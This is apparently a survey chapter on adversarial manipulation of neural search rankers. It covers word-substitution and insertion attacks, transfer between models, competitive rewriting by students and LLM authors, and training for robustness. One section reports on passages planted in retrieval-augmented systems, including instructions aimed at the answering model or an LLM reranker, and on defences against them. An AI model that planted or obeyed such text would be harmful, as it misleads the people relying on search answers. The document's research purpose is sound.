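Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *PRADA*, used an algorithm to search for edits that would raise a document's rank in a BERT ranker, assuming that the attacker could see only the order of the results. They trained a substitute ranker by treating the BERT ranker's first result for each query as relevant and the other 99 as non-relevant. Their method, also called PRADA, uses the substitute to find influential words and replaces them one at a time with near neighbours in counter-fitted word vectors. It keeps a replacement only if the BERT ranker moves the document up.

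Experiments with PRADA used 200 queries from each of two collections, one of long web documents and one of short passages. Each query had nine target texts, one from each group of ten ranks from 11 to 100. PRADA could change up to 50 tokens in a document and 20 in a passage, while the comparison edits replaced 50 words in a document and 20 in a passage. An attempt counted as a success if the target rose in rank at all.

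| Edit | Documents that rose | Passages that rose |
|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 96.7% | 91.4% |
| Overwrite a stretch of text with repeated query words | 93.1% | 99.5% |
| Replace the first words with random words | 65.9% | 9.3% |
| Replace the last words with random words | 10.7% | 20.7% |

Replacing the opening of a long document with random words raised its rank about two thirds of the time, possibly because the opening had shown the document to be off topic. PRADA's success rate of 96.7% is only 31 percentage points higher, although the random edit changed about three times as many words. For passages, the gap is between 71 and 82 points, depending on where the random words go. The passage result is stronger evidence that the choice of words mattered, even though its success rate is lower.

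The replacements didn't always preserve the meaning. Three annotators rated 360 edited documents from 0 to 2, where 2 meant full agreement with the original and 1 meant the original information was still understandable. The average rating was 1.37. In one example, the edits moved a page about Japan's government from position 60 to 35. Changing "today" to "currently" was harmless, but the search also changed "Canada" to "canadian" and referred to the constitution as "he".

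### Words that raise or sink almost anything

In *BERT Rankers are Brittle*, Wang, Lyu and Anand (2022) used white-box access to search for a few tokens to add to a text, without requiring the result to read naturally. They tried to raise documents from the bottom half of a list of 100 and to lower documents from the top half. On average, adding three tokens to the start of a short passage lifted it from below position 50 into the top three, or pushed a highly ranked passage down to between positions 94 and 100. Random tokens in the same place had a much smaller effect.

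On long web documents, edits at the start moved the ranking more than edits in the middle, at the end or at the words with the largest gradients. This agrees with PRADA's random-word result for long documents. A tester who edits only the end of a document could therefore underestimate how much an author can change its ranking.

About half of the tokens that raised a document were words from the query. Wang and colleagues treat this as expected, and some of those rises may have been reasonable. It is harder to defend the other recurring words, such as "tornadoes" and "hurricane", which the search often chose to raise documents for many different queries, and "acceptable", which it often chose to lower them. When Wang and colleagues added the five most frequent lowering words to every top-ranked web document, the documents fell by 83 places on average. Because the same words work across unrelated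 queries, their effect can't depend on what each user asked.

### One inserted word

Karmakar and colleagues, in their January 2026 study, reduced the edit to a single word. They choose it by averaging the vectors of the query's words,

$$\bar v=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}v(q_i),$$

and taking the word in the vocabulary whose vector points most nearly in the same direction. They call this word the query centre.

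They tested three ways of using the word. The first inserts it at the start of the passage, and the second substitutes it for the most similar word in the passage. The third, which was the most effective, uses the ranker's gradients to pick 20 positions, tries the word at each and keeps the position that scores highest. For comparison, they gave PRADA the same white-box access. The table shows the share of passages that rose in the ranking, with the average number of places gained in brackets.

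| Method | BERT, TREC 2019 | BERT, TREC 2020 | monoT5, TREC 2019 | monoT5, TREC 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert at the start | 57% (8.2) | 44% (4.2) | 57% (9.2) | 50% (5.6) |
| Replace a similar word | 38% (4.6) | 31% (2.1) | 54% (7.5) | 46% (4.3) |
| Insert at the best of 20 positions | 91% (13.0) | 87% (9.5) | 65% (11.8) | 59% (8.0) |
| PRADA | 97% (17.8) | 98% (20.1) | 70% (11.6) | 60% (7.4) |

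On the 2019 queries, PRADA changed 12.3% of a passage's tokens against BERT and 9.7% against monoT5. The best one-word method changed 1.5% and 1.2%, respectively. Against monoT5, a one-word edit moved passages about as far in the ranking as PRADA's replacements.

Trying 20 positions for the word adds 34 percentage points to BERT's rate on the 2019 queries but only 8 to monoT5's. Most of monoT5's response therefore comes from having the word in the passage at all, while BERT's depends much more on where the word goes.

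These success rates seem more alarming than the gains in rank because any rise counts as a success, even from position 60 to 59. An average gain of 13 places would take a passage from 60 to 47, where few users would see it. Karmakar and colleagues reply that such moves matter when a later stage accepts only part of the list, which is true near the cut-off. If the next ranker takes only the top 30, moving a passage from 35 to 28 gets it scored.

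The most vulnerable passages were in the middle of the list, at roughly positions 40 to 80. Karmakar and colleagues suggest that passages near the top already have almost the maximum score, while those near the bottom are too far off topic for one word to help. Alternatively, scores may be closer together in the middle, so the same increase moves a passage above more of the others. Plotting both the score shift and the change in position against starting rank would separate the two explanations. If passages at position 60 gain no more in score than passages at position 15, the middle is more vulnerable because of how the scores are spaced, not how the ranker processes the text.

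The best method also needs the model's internals, which an outsider rarely has. But it uses the gradients only to narrow the choice to 20 positions, so anyone who can get scores from the ranker could instead try every position in a 58-word passage with 59 attempts. On a live search engine, though, each attempt would have to wait until the engine crawled the page again.

#### Is the rise a fault?

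Adding a query word to a document should raise its BM25 score too. The fourteen-word xylitol document from the BM25 example scores 22.67 for "xylitol dogs", and adding one more "dogs" raises that to 23.90. Inserting "xylitol" once into a page of the same length that never mentions it would add about 13 points. A rise under BERT might therefore be the same response to keywords that search engines have always had.

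For short queries, the query centre will often be one of the query's own words. If a query has two words whose vectors are orthogonal and equally long, each has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with their average, and few other words are likely to be closer. With six such words, the similarity drops to 0.41, so a word outside the query has a better chance of being closer. Reporting results separately for words inside and outside the query would show how much of the effect comes from exact matching.

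Running BM25 on the same edits, a usual control, would show whether neural rankers are any worse than what they replaced. Putting random words at the same 20 positions, the other usual control, would show whether the choice of word matters. Neither control can show that the neural ranker made a mistake, because an added word sometimes helps the reader, as "xylitol" does on a page about birch sugar.

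Human assessors could settle that question by grading the original and edited passages without knowing which was which. A rise would count as a fault if the edited passage's grade had not improved but it had overtaken a passage with a higher grade. Overtaking an equally relevant passage does users little harm. The TREC sets already contain grades for many of the competing passages, so most of the new work would be grading the edited ones. The study could then report the share of edits that put a worse passage above a better one, instead of "91% rose".

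### Reaching the top ten

*EMPRA* (Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that shifts the vectors of a document's sentences towards the query and the top-ranked document. The method turns the shifted vectors back into text, then inserts the candidate that best balances relevance with fitting smoothly into the document. The paper reports both any gain in rank and the share of documents that enter the top ten.

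Bigdeli and colleagues took 1,000 MS MARCO queries and chose ten target passages for each from a ranked list of up to 1,000, five from positions 51 to 100 and five from positions 996 to 1,000. The ranker under attack was a MiniLM cross-encoder. PRADA, EMPRA and the method from *BERT Rankers are Brittle* all used a BERT model trained on MiniLM's rankings as a substitute for it.

| Method | Any gain, from 51–100 | Into the top ten, from 51–100 | Into the top ten, from 996–1,000 |
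|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 77.9% | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Rewrite by GPT-4 | 94.1% | 65.0% | 28.7% |
| *BERT Rankers are Brittle* | 98.7% | 81.3% | 61.5% |
| Put the query at the start | 100.0% | 86.9% | 47.8% |
| EMPRA | 99.9% | 95.6% | 64.9% |

PRADA improves the rank of more than three quarters of the passages, but only one in 29 reaches the top ten. Four of the five methods are almost indistinguishable in how often they improve a passage's rank at all, but their success rates for moving passages into the top ten range from 65.0% to 95.6%.

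Copying the query to the start of the passage is the comparison that any elaborate method should have to beat. It needs no model and no search, yet of the other methods in the table only EMPRA outperforms it on passages from positions 51 to 100. EMPRA's advantage there is 9 percentage points, and 17 on the lowest passages. A reader who saw only EMPRA's 95.6% might attribute all of it to clever optimisation, when most of it is available to anyone who can paste a question. (The GPT-4 model in the table dates from 2023 and received a single instruction, so its result says little about what a current model could do.)

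EMPRA's inserted text has the same problem as the one-word edits. The method draws the text towards the best-ranked document, so it may add information that the searcher wants. Bigdeli and colleagues had two annotators judge whether the edited passages looked natural and how fluent they were, but not whether they had become more relevant. A passage from position 998 that now contains part of a good answer may deserve to rise, though perhaps not to the top ten.

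### Does an edit work on a ranker the search never used?

An outsider usually can't search for these edits directly on a company's ranker. The threat is greater if an edit that fools one model also fools others, which researchers call transfer.

Song and colleagues found that transfer depended heavily on how similar the models were. They tested it on models that decide whether two sentences are paraphrases, not on document rankers. Of the nonsense texts built for one BERT model, 64.5% also fooled a BERT model trained from a different random starting point, but none fooled RoBERTa, a related model with different initial training.

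The EMPRA results look very different. Bigdeli and colleagues took the passages they had edited to fool MiniLM and scored them with two other cross-encoders, one based on ELECTRA and one on DistilRoBERTa. They also repeated the experiment with a weaker substitute, a BERT model trained without MiniLM's rankings on a separate question-answering dataset, Natural Questions. The figures are the shares of passages from positions 51 to 100 of MiniLM's ranking that entered the top ten.

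| Method and substitute | MiniLM | ELECTRA | DistilRoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMPRA, trained on MiniLM's rankings | 95.6% | 92.2% | 89.6% |
| EMPRA, trained on Natural Questions | 74.3% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| *BERT Rankers are Brittle*, trained on MiniLM's rankings | 81.3% | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| *BERT Rankers are Brittle*, trained on Natural Questions | 43.4% | 46.8% | 39.3% |

EMPRA's results fell by at most 10 percentage points after a switch to a ranker the search had never used, but by 21 to 25 points after a switch to a weaker substitute. In this experiment, an attacker would gain more from a good substitute than from knowing which ranker they were attacking.

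All three target rankers were trained on MS MARCO, so they may share behaviors that a ranker with other training data would lack. High transfer between rankers is also hard to interpret. Text that Song and colleagues fitted to one model, without the query's words, failed on a model with different initial training. Text about the query succeeded on every model tested, but it may have done so by making the passage more relevant.

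Scoring the edited passages with BM25, which shares no training with the neural rankers, would help to separate these explanations. So would including the copied query in the transfer test, which Bigdeli and colleagues did only for MiniLM. If the copied query transfers as well as EMPRA's text, the rankers probably all over-reward query wording, rather than sharing a subtler flaw that only a search for edits can find.

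### False passages that have to pass a reranker

Some attackers mainly want to change the answer that a language model writes from search results, rather than the results themselves. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that retrieve passages and give the best ones to a language model. The attacker plants a passage that supports a chosen wrong answer to a question. Yang and colleagues measured how often the model gave the chosen answer across 500 questions, first without a reranker and then with one they had trained on ordinary documents.

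| Planted text | No reranker | MiniLM reranker | ELECTRA reranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the answering model | 67.2% | 2.4% | 4.6% |
| CorruptRAG-AS, an earlier attack | 85.8% | 3.0% | 7.0% |
| PoisonedRAG, an earlier attack (black-box) | 72.6% | 34.8% | 31.6% |
| Disinformation | 37.0% | 27.6% | 30.2% |

The rerankers blocked most of the planted instructions but had much less effect on plain disinformation. This is to be expected from models that rank by relevance, because a command to another model is a poor answer to the question, while a false passage can be on topic and well written.

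A reranker alone may not provide this much protection. Many of these attacks put the question into the planted passage so that the retriever will find it. Yang and colleagues describe a defence that cancels this advantage by appending the same question to every candidate before reranking. An ordinary search engine doesn't do this, and the success of copied queries against MiniLM in the EMPRA experiments suggests that appending the question could matter a great deal. Testing the reranker with and without the appended question would show how much of the protection comes from the reranker and how much from the question.

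Yang and colleagues then designed an attack to work against rerankers. A language model writes the false passage in a style that rerankers tend to favour, and a white-box search makes character-level changes to about 1% of the text. They report that the attack remains effective with a reranker in place and transfers to other models. A system that blocks older attacks may therefore still be vulnerable to one designed against it.

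### Claims and instructions inside a document

An author can also insert a sentence claiming that the document answers the query, or an instruction to rank it first. These insertions need separate tests from word replacement. Tamber and colleagues found that training a model to resist changed words does not protect it well against inserted text, so passing a synonym search is little evidence that a ranker would resist an inserted sentence.

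In 2025, Tamber and Lin tested the simplest way to make an unrelated passage look relevant, which is to insert the query into it. MiniLM seldom ranked the altered passage first. In 2026, Tamber and colleagues extended the method. They placed the query or an unrelated sentence at the start, middle or end of the text, and also had a language model work it into the text. A reranker that detects a pasted query might not detect one that fits the surrounding sentences.

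A conventional cross-encoder processes an instruction in a document like any other document text, because it was trained to output a score and not to follow commands. An LLM reranker receives its instructions and the candidate documents in the same prompt, so it could process a sentence in a document as part of its task. PRADA, EMPRA and the one-word study all used rankers that don't take written instructions, so their success rates can't be used to estimate this risk.

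A test of instructions planted in a document needs a control sentence of similar length, vocabulary and position that describes the document but gives no command. If both sentences raise the document's rank equally, the reranker is responding to the wording about relevance. If only the command raises it, the reranker is probably following the command. The test should use both sentences in relevant and irrelevant documents, because ranking an irrelevant document above a relevant one is a clear error.

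With a listwise reranker, the tester should also repeat the comparison over several candidate orders and record what happens to the other documents. One planted sentence could disrupt the whole ranking, or make the model return an incomplete list, without raising the document that contains it. Filters need separate tests for commands and for copied queries, because the filter that Vo and colleagues tried caught commands but usually missed copied queries.

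## Testing against authors who rewrite to rank higher

A search for adversarial edits changes one document while its competitors stay the same, so it measures an edit's effect only before other authors respond. On the web, competing authors also see the new ranking, and some revise their pages. If an inserted word lifts a page from fifth place to first, the author whose page fell to second may copy the word, and it may soon give no advantage because every page contains it.

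Kurland and Tennenholtz (2022), in *Competitive Search*, argue that this matters even when authors avoid spam and make only legitimate revisions to rank higher, which is known as white-hat search engine optimisation. They describe a game-theoretic analysis by Ben Basat and colleagues, which shows that the usual policy of ranking documents by their probability of relevance can serve users badly in the long run if documents cover several topics. Suppose one page explains what xylitol does to dogs and what it does to ferrets. Pages that discuss only dogs outrank it for queries about dogs, so its author cuts the part about ferrets. Every ranking was correct, but if no other page covered ferrets, that information is gone. A fixed test collection would not reveal the loss because it would still contain the old page.

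The retrieval axioms have the same problem. TFC1 rewards an extra query word because authors normally use a word when their page is about that topic. When authors add the word to rank higher, it is weaker evidence of what the page is about.

### How a ranking competition works

A ranking competition replaces the fixed documents with authors who are trying to win.

1. The organisers choose a query and give every author the same example of a relevant document.
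2. Each author submits a document.
3. A ranker, whose workings the authors don't know, orders the submissions.
4. The authors see the order and each other's documents, but no scores.
5. They revise, the organisers rank the new versions, and the cycle repeats for a set number of rounds.

The organisers keep every version so that assessors can later grade the documents from each round and check whether the competition made the pages better or worse for readers.

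### Losers copy the winner

Raifer, Raiber and colleagues (2017), in *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory*, ran such a competition with 52 students, who earned course credit for high ranks. It covered 31 queries and lasted eight rounds. For nearly every query, five students competed, each writing a text of up to 150 words. The ranker was LambdaMART with 25 features, so the results show how authors respond to a feature-based ranker. Wu and colleagues later used these documents to compare neural rankers with older ones.

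The students gradually made their documents resemble the latest winner. Raifer and colleagues followed documents that lost at least four rounds in a row before winning. On measures such as the share of query words present, these documents moved towards the winners' values, whether they had started above or below them. The imitation was regular enough to predict results. A classifier with no information about the ranker compared each losing document with its own previous version and with the previous winner. In rounds that a previous loser won, it picked the winner about three times in four, compared with about one time in four for a random guess.

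Game theory suggests why imitating the winner is sensible. An author might believe that the score peaks at some number of query words and falls steadily on either side. If the author's page has two query words and lost to a page with six, the peak must be above two, so the only useful direction is towards the winner. Raifer and colleagues proved that moving towards the winner minimises an author's worst-case regret if the score has a single peak and changes carry a small penalty. LambdaMART's scores don't have a single peak, so the theorem explains why authors imitate winners but not how LambdaMART scores their pages.

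Relevance fell as the competition went on. Far fewer documents were judged relevant by four or five of the five assessors than by three, and the quality of the ranking declined too. The organisers' reward scheme also contributed to the decline. From the second round, they rewarded documents that differed from the relevant example, and some students responded by adding noise and irrelevant material. A parallel group that revised under the same reward but never saw a ranking would have shown how much of the decline came from competing for rank.

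### How large a change reverses two documents

Goren, Kurland and colleagues (2018), in *Ranking Robustness Under Adversarial Document Manipulations*, gave ranking robustness a formal definition. They represent each document as a vector of features and ask how far the lower of two documents must move to overtake the higher one. For a ranker *f* that places *d*<sub>1</sub> above *d*<sub>2</sub>, pairwise robustness is

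$$\rho=\min_v\lVert v\rVert\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(d_2+v)>f(d_1).$$

This is a worst case, and it doesn't show how two rankers respond to the same edit. For that, Goren and colleagues define stability. A ranker is stable at level *K* for a change *v* if, for every document,

$$|f(d+v)-f(d)|\le K\lVert v\rVert.$$

A linear ranker, *f*(*d*) = *w*·*d* + *b*, always satisfies this with *K* equal to the length of its weight vector *w*. Regularisation, a training penalty on large weights, shortens *w*. This leads to their main formal result, that stronger regularisation makes a linear ranker's scores more stable, other things being equal.

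More stable scores don't guarantee a more stable order, though. With weights *w* = (3, 4), two documents with features (2, 1) and (1, 1) score 10 and 7. The smallest change that closes the gap is the gap divided by the length of *w*, or 3/5 = 0.6. Halving both weights halves the gap to 1.5 and the length to 2.5, so the smallest change is still 0.6. Regularisation therefore protects the order only if it changes the balance between features, for instance by reducing the ranker's dependence on one that authors can easily manipulate.

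Goren and colleagues conjecture that the more a learned ranker varies with its training sample, the less robust its rankings are. Evidence from the student competitions supports this. Stronger regularisation made the rankings of both RankSVM and LambdaMART more stable, and LambdaMART, which has higher variance, was less robust than RankSVM.

They left the effect on relevance for later work. Relevance could suffer, because a ranker that barely responds to small changes in a text's embedding will also miss negations, which hardly change the embedding.

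### Language models as authors

Student competitions are slow, and each new ranker requires a new competition. Goren, Kurland and colleagues (2020), in *Ranking-Incentivized Quality Preserving Content Modification*, automated the author's role by replacing one passage of a document with another, chosen to raise the document's rank while keeping its quality. Bardas, Mordo and colleagues (2025), in *White Hat Search Engine Optimization using Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o revise the whole document. They gave the model the query, the current text and examples of past rankings, and instructed it to stay very close to the original. In the pairwise version of the prompt, the examples were pairs of earlier documents, with an indication of which had ranked higher. In the listwise version, they were complete rankings.

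They measured scaled promotion, which is the number of places a document gained divided by the most it could have gained. A move from fifth to second scores 3/4. Losses count in the same way, with a minus sign. To measure faithfulness, they used an entailment model to find the share of sentences in the revision that follow from the previous version, then divided it by the share that the previous version gets when compared with itself.

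| Ranker and setting | Author | Scaled promotion | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LambdaMART, replay | Passage replacement | 0.309 | 0.786 |
| LambdaMART, replay | GPT-4o, pairwise | 0.345 | 0.570 |
| LambdaMART, replay | GPT-4o, listwise | 0.315 | 0.616 |
| E5, replay | GPT-4o, pairwise | 0.241 | 0.623 |
| E5, replay | GPT-4o, listwise | 0.341 | 0.711 |
| E5, live | GPT-4o, pairwise | 0.098 | 0.839 |
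| E5, live | Students facing it | 0.029 | 0.821 |
| E5, live | GPT-4o, listwise | 0.050 | 0.875 |
| E5, live | Students facing it | −0.013 | 0.865 |

(E5 is an embedding model.)

In the replays, GPT-4o revised one document from a finished competition, and its revision competed against the students' real next versions. These figures overstate GPT-4o's performance. It never revised the document in first place, so its documents had more room to rise. If the new order were random, a document that started between second and fifth would average a promotion of 0.125. Bardas and colleagues also picked these two prompts from 192 variants because those prompts did well on the same replays.

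The live contests are the better evidence. Students competed for three rounds without knowing that one of their opponents was a program. GPT-4o still did better than the students on average, but by only 0.06 to 0.07, and neither difference is reported as statistically significant. Its documents also seem to have been more useful, since assessors judged 80% of them relevant, compared with 64% and 66% of the students' documents in the two contests. A rise in rank is not evidence against the ranker when the documents are also more relevant to this degree.

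Faithfulness can mislead because it checks only whether the revision follows from the original. If an author cuts a ten-sentence page to three of its original sentences, all three still follow from the original, so the score stays high even though most of the information is gone. If the author instead adds two true and useful sentences, only ten of the twelve follow from the original, and the score falls to about 0.83. Using the entailment model to check whether the original follows from the revision would reveal the deleted facts.

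#### Competitions without people

A tester can repeat a competition as often as needed when language models are the only authors. Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues (2025), in *CSP*, built a simulator for such competitions and ran them for 30 rounds on 30 queries. They compared some of these with a seven-round student competition that used the same E5 ranker and the same number of authors. They counted wins but didn't measure promotion or faithfulness.

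Like the students, the models imitated winning documents. After seven rounds, four student authors averaged 3.8 distinct documents between them, and four Llama 3.1 authors averaged 3.6 or 3.75, depending on the prompt. With five Gemma 2 authors, the number eventually fell to about 2.5. On average, 2.3 to 2.7 of the three assessors rated the models' winning documents as valid text rather than spam or keyword stuffing, compared with 2.05 to 2.15 for the students' winners. But the models' documents were slightly less relevant.

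The most successful student won 2.62 times an equal share of rounds, and the most successful model won 1.4 times. Among four equally good authors, luck alone would give the best one about 1.8 times an equal share over the students' seven rounds and 1.4 times over the models' thirty. So the models were about evenly matched, while some students were better than others. Simulated authors that are all copies of one model may poorly represent a market with a few very skilled competitors.

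*CSP* also reports that the choice of language model affected the course of a competition more than the choice of ranker did. A tester who simulates authors with only one model may get results that are specific to that model.

#### Authors trained on the ranking

A language model acting as an author can be shown past rankings in its prompt, but it can also be trained on rankings to write documents that rank higher. *RLRF* (Mordo, Dekel and colleagues, 2025) simulated competitions between copies of a small language model and took the highest- and lowest-ranked documents from each round. It then trained the model to make texts like the highest-ranked documents more probable and texts like the lowest-ranked ones less probable. The method needs only the order of the results, which any publisher can see.

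Each trained author then faced four untrained ones for 30 rounds on each of 50 new queries, so an equal share of wins would be 20%. The best, a Mistral model with 8 billion parameters, won 60% of rounds against other models and 75% against untrained copies of itself. When the training data came from separate rewrites of a document instead of competitions, the same model won only 29% and 58%. Learning which rewrites rank higher evidently helped less than also learning from opponents who respond. Results also varied by model, and a trained Llama won 24% of rounds against mixed opponents, no more than the best untrained author.

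Some of the skill transferred to other rankers. The Mistral author trained on E5 won 27% to 29% under three rankers it had not trained on. One trained on Contriever, another embedding model, won 44% to 58%. The 58% was under BM25, so the Contriever author must have learned to use the query's words more or to write more briefly, though it may also have learned something about meaning.

Faithfulness to the initial document stayed above 0.5 for the first four rounds, and the trained author was more faithful than the untrained one in most rounds. Ranking higher did not require straying further from the original in this experiment. But with a score just above 0.5, nearly half of a document's sentences could still contain something the original doesn't support.

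### Do neural rankers prefer machine-written text?

If a ranker favours text because a language model wrote it, an author can gain rank without improving the page. Dai and colleagues reported such a preference in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* (2024), and Nachimovsky, Tennenholtz and Kurland accept it as a finding about LLM rankers in *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025). The cause is harder to establish because a rewrite, like any free paraphrase, may rise because it is clearer or shorter than the original. The title of *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* suggests that rankers may learn the preference from training on relevance labels. A ranker may also favour wording that its own underlying model would produce.

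Nachimovsky and colleagues provide evidence on that last explanation. They had different authors revise documents from earlier student competitions and measured scaled promotion under several rankers. The embedding-based author in the table only replaces one sentence with a sentence from another document, which it chooses using E5's vectors.

| Author | BM25 | E5 | Gemma as ranker | Llama as ranker |
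|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.071 | 0.183 | 0.117 | 0.078 |
| Embedding-based (E5) | 0.229 | 0.329 | 0.183 | 0.092 |
| Gemma | 0.217 | 0.264 | 0.497 | 0.280 |
| Llama | 0.084 | 0.240 | 0.354 | 0.640 |

Each language model's rewrites gained the most when the same model ranked them. Averaged over the two models, the gain was 0.25 larger than when the other model did the ranking. Each model wrote for both rankers and ranked rewrites from both writers, so this difference can't come from one model being better at rewriting or easier to influence as a ranker.

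This result doesn't isolate the effect of machine-written style, though, because the authors were trying to gain rank and Nachimovsky and colleagues chose each author's settings to maximise its promotion under each ranker. A model that revises a page to seem relevant will naturally do best when the same model judges relevance. Under E5, the largest gain in the table came from moving existing sentences around, and Llama's revisions did only slightly better than the students'. Matching the ranker's way of scoring seems to matter at least as much as having a machine write the text.

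A second experiment combined human and LLM documents in one collection. For human queries, the LLM rankers' nDCG for the top result was 92.8 on human documents, 91.3 on LLM documents and 89.8 on the mixture. This drop is poor evidence that neural rankers in particular prefer machine-written text, because the scores of word-counting rankers fell almost as far, from 92.6 and 91.8 to 90.1. The mixed lists were also longer, with five documents rather than two or three, so rankers had more chances to put the wrong document first.

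A cleaner test would have one model rewrite human documents for clarity, without seeing the query or any ranking, and have a person do the same. The tester would match the versions for length, check that they state the same things, and score them all with BM25 and with rankers built on different models. If the machine version scored higher than the human rewrite but readers did not grade it higher, the preference for it would be a fault.

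### Rewrites with and without evidence

Authors can also gain rank by inventing attractive facts, and graders who judge only relevance can miss this. *GroundedGEO* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 50 product queries, using five versions of one listing for each query. The first version was plain. The second added relevant claims backed by records such as buyer reviews and certification registers, and the third added relevant claims with no backing. The fourth added details irrelevant to the query, and the fifth presented unsupported claims as if they came from a third party. The additions matched in length and number of claims. Each version competed with the same four listings in three different orders.

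With Qwen2.5-7B as a listwise ranker, unsupported claims raised a listing by 0.065 to 0.092 of the full range of positions, or between a quarter and slightly over a third of a place among five candidates. Supported claims had no significant effect. The ranker received no evidence, so the lack of support itself can't explain the gain. A more likely reason is that sellers who invent claims can fit them to the query, while honest sellers are limited to the facts available.

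Among the other models, MiMo-v2.5 showed only weak signs of the effect and GLM-5.3-Flash showed none. DeepSeek-Flash, which scored each listing separately, showed the opposite effect. It placed plain listings in its top three 84% of the time, those with supported claims 75% and those with unsupported claims 65%. Auditing one ranker therefore can't show whether another rewards unsupported claims.

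No ranker that receives only the text can tell a true claim from an identical false one. Xia and colleagues therefore compare each claim with a file of records and subtract a penalty:

$$s_G=s_0-\lambda U.$$

Here *s*<sub>0</sub> is DeepSeek-Flash's score from 0 to 100, and in this experiment *U* is the share of a listing's query-relevant claims that the records don't support. With λ = 40, a listing that scores 80 and has one unsupported claim out of three drops to 66.7. This penalty cut the top-three rate of listings with unsupported claims from 65% to 43% and left honest listings unchanged. Adding records that supported the same claims, without changing the listings' wording, returned the rate to 65%.

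Those results used labels the researchers knew because they had written the listings. None of the three automatic judges met the reliability standard set in advance, a κ of at least 0.60 with human labels. The best reached 0.44, although its penalties came fairly close to having the intended effect on the ranking.

Missing records are a more basic problem, because "unsupported" means only that the file contains no evidence for a claim. When Xia and colleagues removed the records behind the honest claims, the honest listings' top-three rate fell from 75% to 45%, almost as low as the rate for the invented ones. A small seller with accurate claims and few reviews could rank lower for the same reason.

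### Telling a better page from a better-ranked one

A rise in rank fits both a better page and a ranker that an author has learned to please. To separate them, the tester needs to know what the revision did for readers. These revisions of a page about xylitol and pets might all gain rank for "xylitol dogs":

| Revision | Effect on a reader who searches for "xylitol dogs" | What the gain means |
|---|---|---|
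| Adds the toxic dose, with a source | The page answers more of the question | The ranker rewarded an improvement |
| Repeats the query in the first sentence | None | The revision pleased only the ranker |
| Adds an invented endorsement by vets | The page seems better until someone checks | A relevance grade alone would miss the fault |
| Removes the section on ferrets | The page is shorter and more direct | Better for this query, but a loss for people with ferrets |

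The tester should first score the old and new versions against the same unchanged competitors. Otherwise the page may rise only because a competitor's revision lowered that competitor's score. People who don't know which version is which then grade both for relevance. An entailment model checks each version's claims against the other version to find those the author added or removed, and a person checks the added claims against outside evidence.

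Testing the revision on a second ranker helps to interpret the gain. If a revision rises under a ranker built on the author's own language model but not under BM25 or an unrelated neural ranker, and readers see no improvement, the author has probably matched that model's tendencies. A gain under every ranker is less conclusive, because repeating the query can raise a document's rank under all of them.

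None of this shows how a ranker changes a collection over time. To measure that, the tester can run the same competition under the old and new rankers, with the same queries, authors and number of rounds. After each round, assessors grade the top result, and the tester counts the distinct documents and the distinct facts across them. The ferret section would show up in the count of facts even if every grade for "xylitol dogs" improved. A third run, in which the authors revise without seeing a ranking, measures how much the collection would change anyway. If language models act as the authors, the tester should use at least two different models, including some trained against the ranker under test, because prompted authors usually lost to trained ones in *RLRF*.

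## Making a ranker more robust and checking that it worked

An operator whose ranker fails these tests can retrain it, change how it computes its score, screen documents before they reach it, or give its score less weight. In *Robust Neural Information Retrieval*, Liu and colleagues say that defences of every kind still face attacks nobody prepared for and the overhead of running in a live engine.

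### Training on edited documents

Data augmentation is the simplest repair. For each training document, the engineer makes a few copies with randomly chosen synonyms and trains the ranker on them with the original's label. Random synonyms are rarely the most damaging ones, so adversarial training searches for edits that disrupt the ranker's results and trains on those. Both methods assume that the original label is still correct for the edited document. If a synonym list includes "harmless" as a substitute for "toxic", the ranker learns to treat the two words as interchangeable.

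Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Perturbation-Invariant Adversarial Training for Neural Ranking Models*, compared both methods with their own, called PIAT. Its loss has two terms:

$$L=\lambda L_{\text{rank}}+(1-\lambda)L_{\text{change}}.$$

The first term is an ordinary ranking loss that rewards placing the relevant passage above the others. The second penalises the ranker if its output changes when some of the candidates are replaced by edited versions. One version of this penalty converts the scores in each list into shares that add up to 1, *p* for the original list and *p*′ for the edited one, and measures how far apart they are:

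$$p_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}},\qquad L_{\text{change}}=\sum_j p_j\log\frac{p_j}{p'_j}.$$

Suppose three documents score 2, 1 and 0, so their shares are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. An edit raises the third document's score to 2.5, which puts it first and changes the shares to 0.33, 0.12 and 0.55. The penalty is 0.47. If the edit had left the score at 0, the penalty would be zero.

The penalty needs no relevance labels because its target is the ranker's own output on the original documents, so PIAT can use large numbers of unlabelled documents. But if an edit changes what a document states, the penalty also discourages a justified change in score.

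Liu and colleagues thought that this version penalized a single document's jump to the top too lightly, so they also tried versions that compare the order of the whole list. They tested a BERT ranker on 1,000 MS MARCO queries, each with nine passages edited using PRADA's synonym search.

| Training | MRR@10, original passages | MRR@10, with edited passages | Edited passages that rose |
|---|---|---|---|
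| Standard | 0.383 | 0.323 | 92.1% |
| Data augmentation | 0.371 | 0.332 | 63.2% |
| Adversarial training | 0.374 | 0.345 | 55.1% |
| PIAT, comparing shares | 0.386 | 0.369 | 41.2% |
| PIAT, comparing order (ListNet) | 0.389 | 0.373 | 36.1% |

Data augmentation and adversarial training both reduce a ranker's accuracy somewhat on the original passages. Liu and colleagues explain this trade-off by dividing a ranker's errors into two kinds: documents that are in the wrong place before any edit, and documents that are in the right place but close enough to a boundary that an allowed edit can move them. Standard training reduces only the first kind, and training that concentrates on the second can increase the first.

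In PIAT, λ sets the balance between accuracy and robustness. Liu and colleagues used 0.5 in their main experiments and also tried values from 0.2 to 0.8. Very high values greatly reduced robustness for a tiny gain in accuracy, and very low values did the reverse. With a suitable λ, PIAT doesn't seem to reduce accuracy on these passages, so the trade-off isn't inevitable.

The results are weaker evidence of robustness to other attacks, because PIAT used the same kind of synonym search in training and testing. Even against that search, more than a third of the edited passages rose in the ranking. Preparing the training data also required running the search on about a million passages, ten for each of 100,000 queries.

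### Whether protection carries over to other attacks

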